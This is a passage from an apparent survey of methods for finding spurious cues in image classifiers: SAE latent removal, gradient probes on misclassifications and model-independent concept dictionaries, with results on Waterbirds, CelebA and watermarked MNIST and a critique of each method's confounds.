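The rise from 0.48 to 0.71 is the largest in the table, and removing the same number of random features made the result much worse. But the two columns cannot show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring the background. An intervention that made the classifier answer "waterbird" more often would also raise accuracy on waterbirds and lower it on landbirds. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, moving the threshold until accuracy on landbirds falls to 0.95 would raise accuracy on waterbirds to about 0.64.

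Accuracy on landbirds over water would help separate the two explanations. It should rise if the classifier relies less on the background, and fall if the classifier has only become more likely to predict "waterbird".

Choosing what to remove is also difficult when the cue and the class are correlated. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects SAE latents whose average activation is higher on training images with a cue than on images without it, and sets those latents to zero. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. A latent that is 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, whatever the background, then averages 0.95 on images with water and 0.05 on images with land. The method would remove this latent as a water feature, although it detects waterbirds. Comparing waterbirds on water with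 waterbirds on land would avoid this mistake.

The same problem could affect the lists that Chen and colleagues compare, because most of their training images with water backgrounds show waterbirds. It might explain why accuracy on landbirds fell slightly.

### Gradient probes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for cues in a classifier's mistakes instead of in co-occurrence. If a network relies on water to recognise waterbirds, it will miss waterbirds on land, and the easiest way to correct such a mistake is to add a "water" feature to its activations. When the network calls a landbird on water a waterbird, the easiest correction is to remove the "water" feature.

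The method first splits the activations for small patches of the pictures into a few concepts, each of which can only be added, never subtracted. For every misclassified picture, it then computes

a′ = a − δ∇L(a),

where a is the list of activations, ∇L(a) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and δ is the size of the step. The weights stay the same. The method compares the concepts active in a and in a′, and gives each concept the score

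S = ½(E_FN + E_FP).

E_FN is the net share of false negatives (missed pictures of the class) in which the step switches the concept on. E_FP is the net share of false positives (pictures wrongly assigned to the class) in which the step switches the concept off. If these shares are 70% and 50%, the score is 0.6. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a spurious cue if its score exceeds 0.55.

They tested the method on three datasets in which a known cue matched the label 95% of the time in training: coloured digits, Waterbirds, and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they then removed the flagged concepts without retraining the network. The table shows accuracy on the worst-affected group, with standard errors over ten runs.

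| Concepts removed | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| Flagged by the gradient probe | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| Same number at random | 43.7 ± 8.5 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

On Waterbirds, overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%, and the flagged concepts mostly showed plants for landbirds and the sea for waterbirds. The CelebA result is less clear because the random control varied a lot between runs. The flagged CelebA concepts were only weakly correlated with gender and seemed to represent the length and shape of hair. Removing concepts from the digit networks had mixed effects.

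As a null model, Vitry and colleagues also trained networks on digits whose colours were unrelated to their labels, and found no colour concept in them. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, but the threshold for flagging a concept was 0.55, so this does not rule out false alarms between 0.55 and 0.7.

The method needs mistakes, but an ImageNet class has only 50 validation images, so a network that gets 80% of them right makes ten mistakes. When there are too few, Vitry and colleagues recommend adding pictures chosen to provoke more. For "hummingbird", these could be birds away from feeders and bees on feeders, but choosing them would require already suspecting that the network relies on feeders.

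### Concepts defined outside the model

Neurons, latents and transcoder features all differ between models, which makes it hard to check whether two models use the same cue. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, define the concepts in the pictures instead. Their method, DictXAI, writes each picture x as

x = r + α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K,

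where each d is a fixed pattern of pixels from a dictionary, most of the weights α are zero, and r is whatever the patterns leave out. Including r means that the sum reproduces the picture exactly, so the model's prediction does not change. The simplest way to measure a pattern's importance is to subtract it and see how much the model's output f falls:

Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ).

The same dictionary works for any model that takes the same pictures. One could also use it on a single unit by letting f be the unit's activation.

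Schnake and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They added a watermark to every training picture of a 6 and trained five copies of a small network. They tried three watermarks: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varied, and a small sign in the corner. They then removed from the training pictures the dictionary patterns most associated with the watermark, and trained new networks from scratch. The watermark was equally common on all digits in the test pictures, so a network that relied on it would make mistakes.

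With the best number of patterns removed, which was 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the dictionary, the new networks came within 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points of networks trained on clean pictures. Removing individual pixels with a standard heatmap method took 7.5%, 9.6% and 5.7% of the pixels and left visible grey patches. Four other methods did no better than the original network on the stripe and the dotted line.

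Schnake and colleagues ranked the patterns using a mask of the watermark's true position, as a stand-in for a human inspector. The experiment therefore shows how cleanly the dictionary can remove a known watermark, but doesn't test how well the method finds an unknown one. They also chose the best number of patterns by accuracy on the test pictures, which makes the results somewhat optimistic for every method.

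A dictionary that does not depend on the model can still depend on a dataset. Schnake and colleagues learned their dictionary from the watermarked pictures, so a watermark that always had the same position relative to a stroke could in principle end up in the same pattern as the stroke. They also describe dictionaries built from mathematical formulas, which avoid this problem but need many more patterns. Fixed pixel patterns suit stripes and printed marks better than feeders, which come in many shapes and whose appearance changes with the viewing angle.
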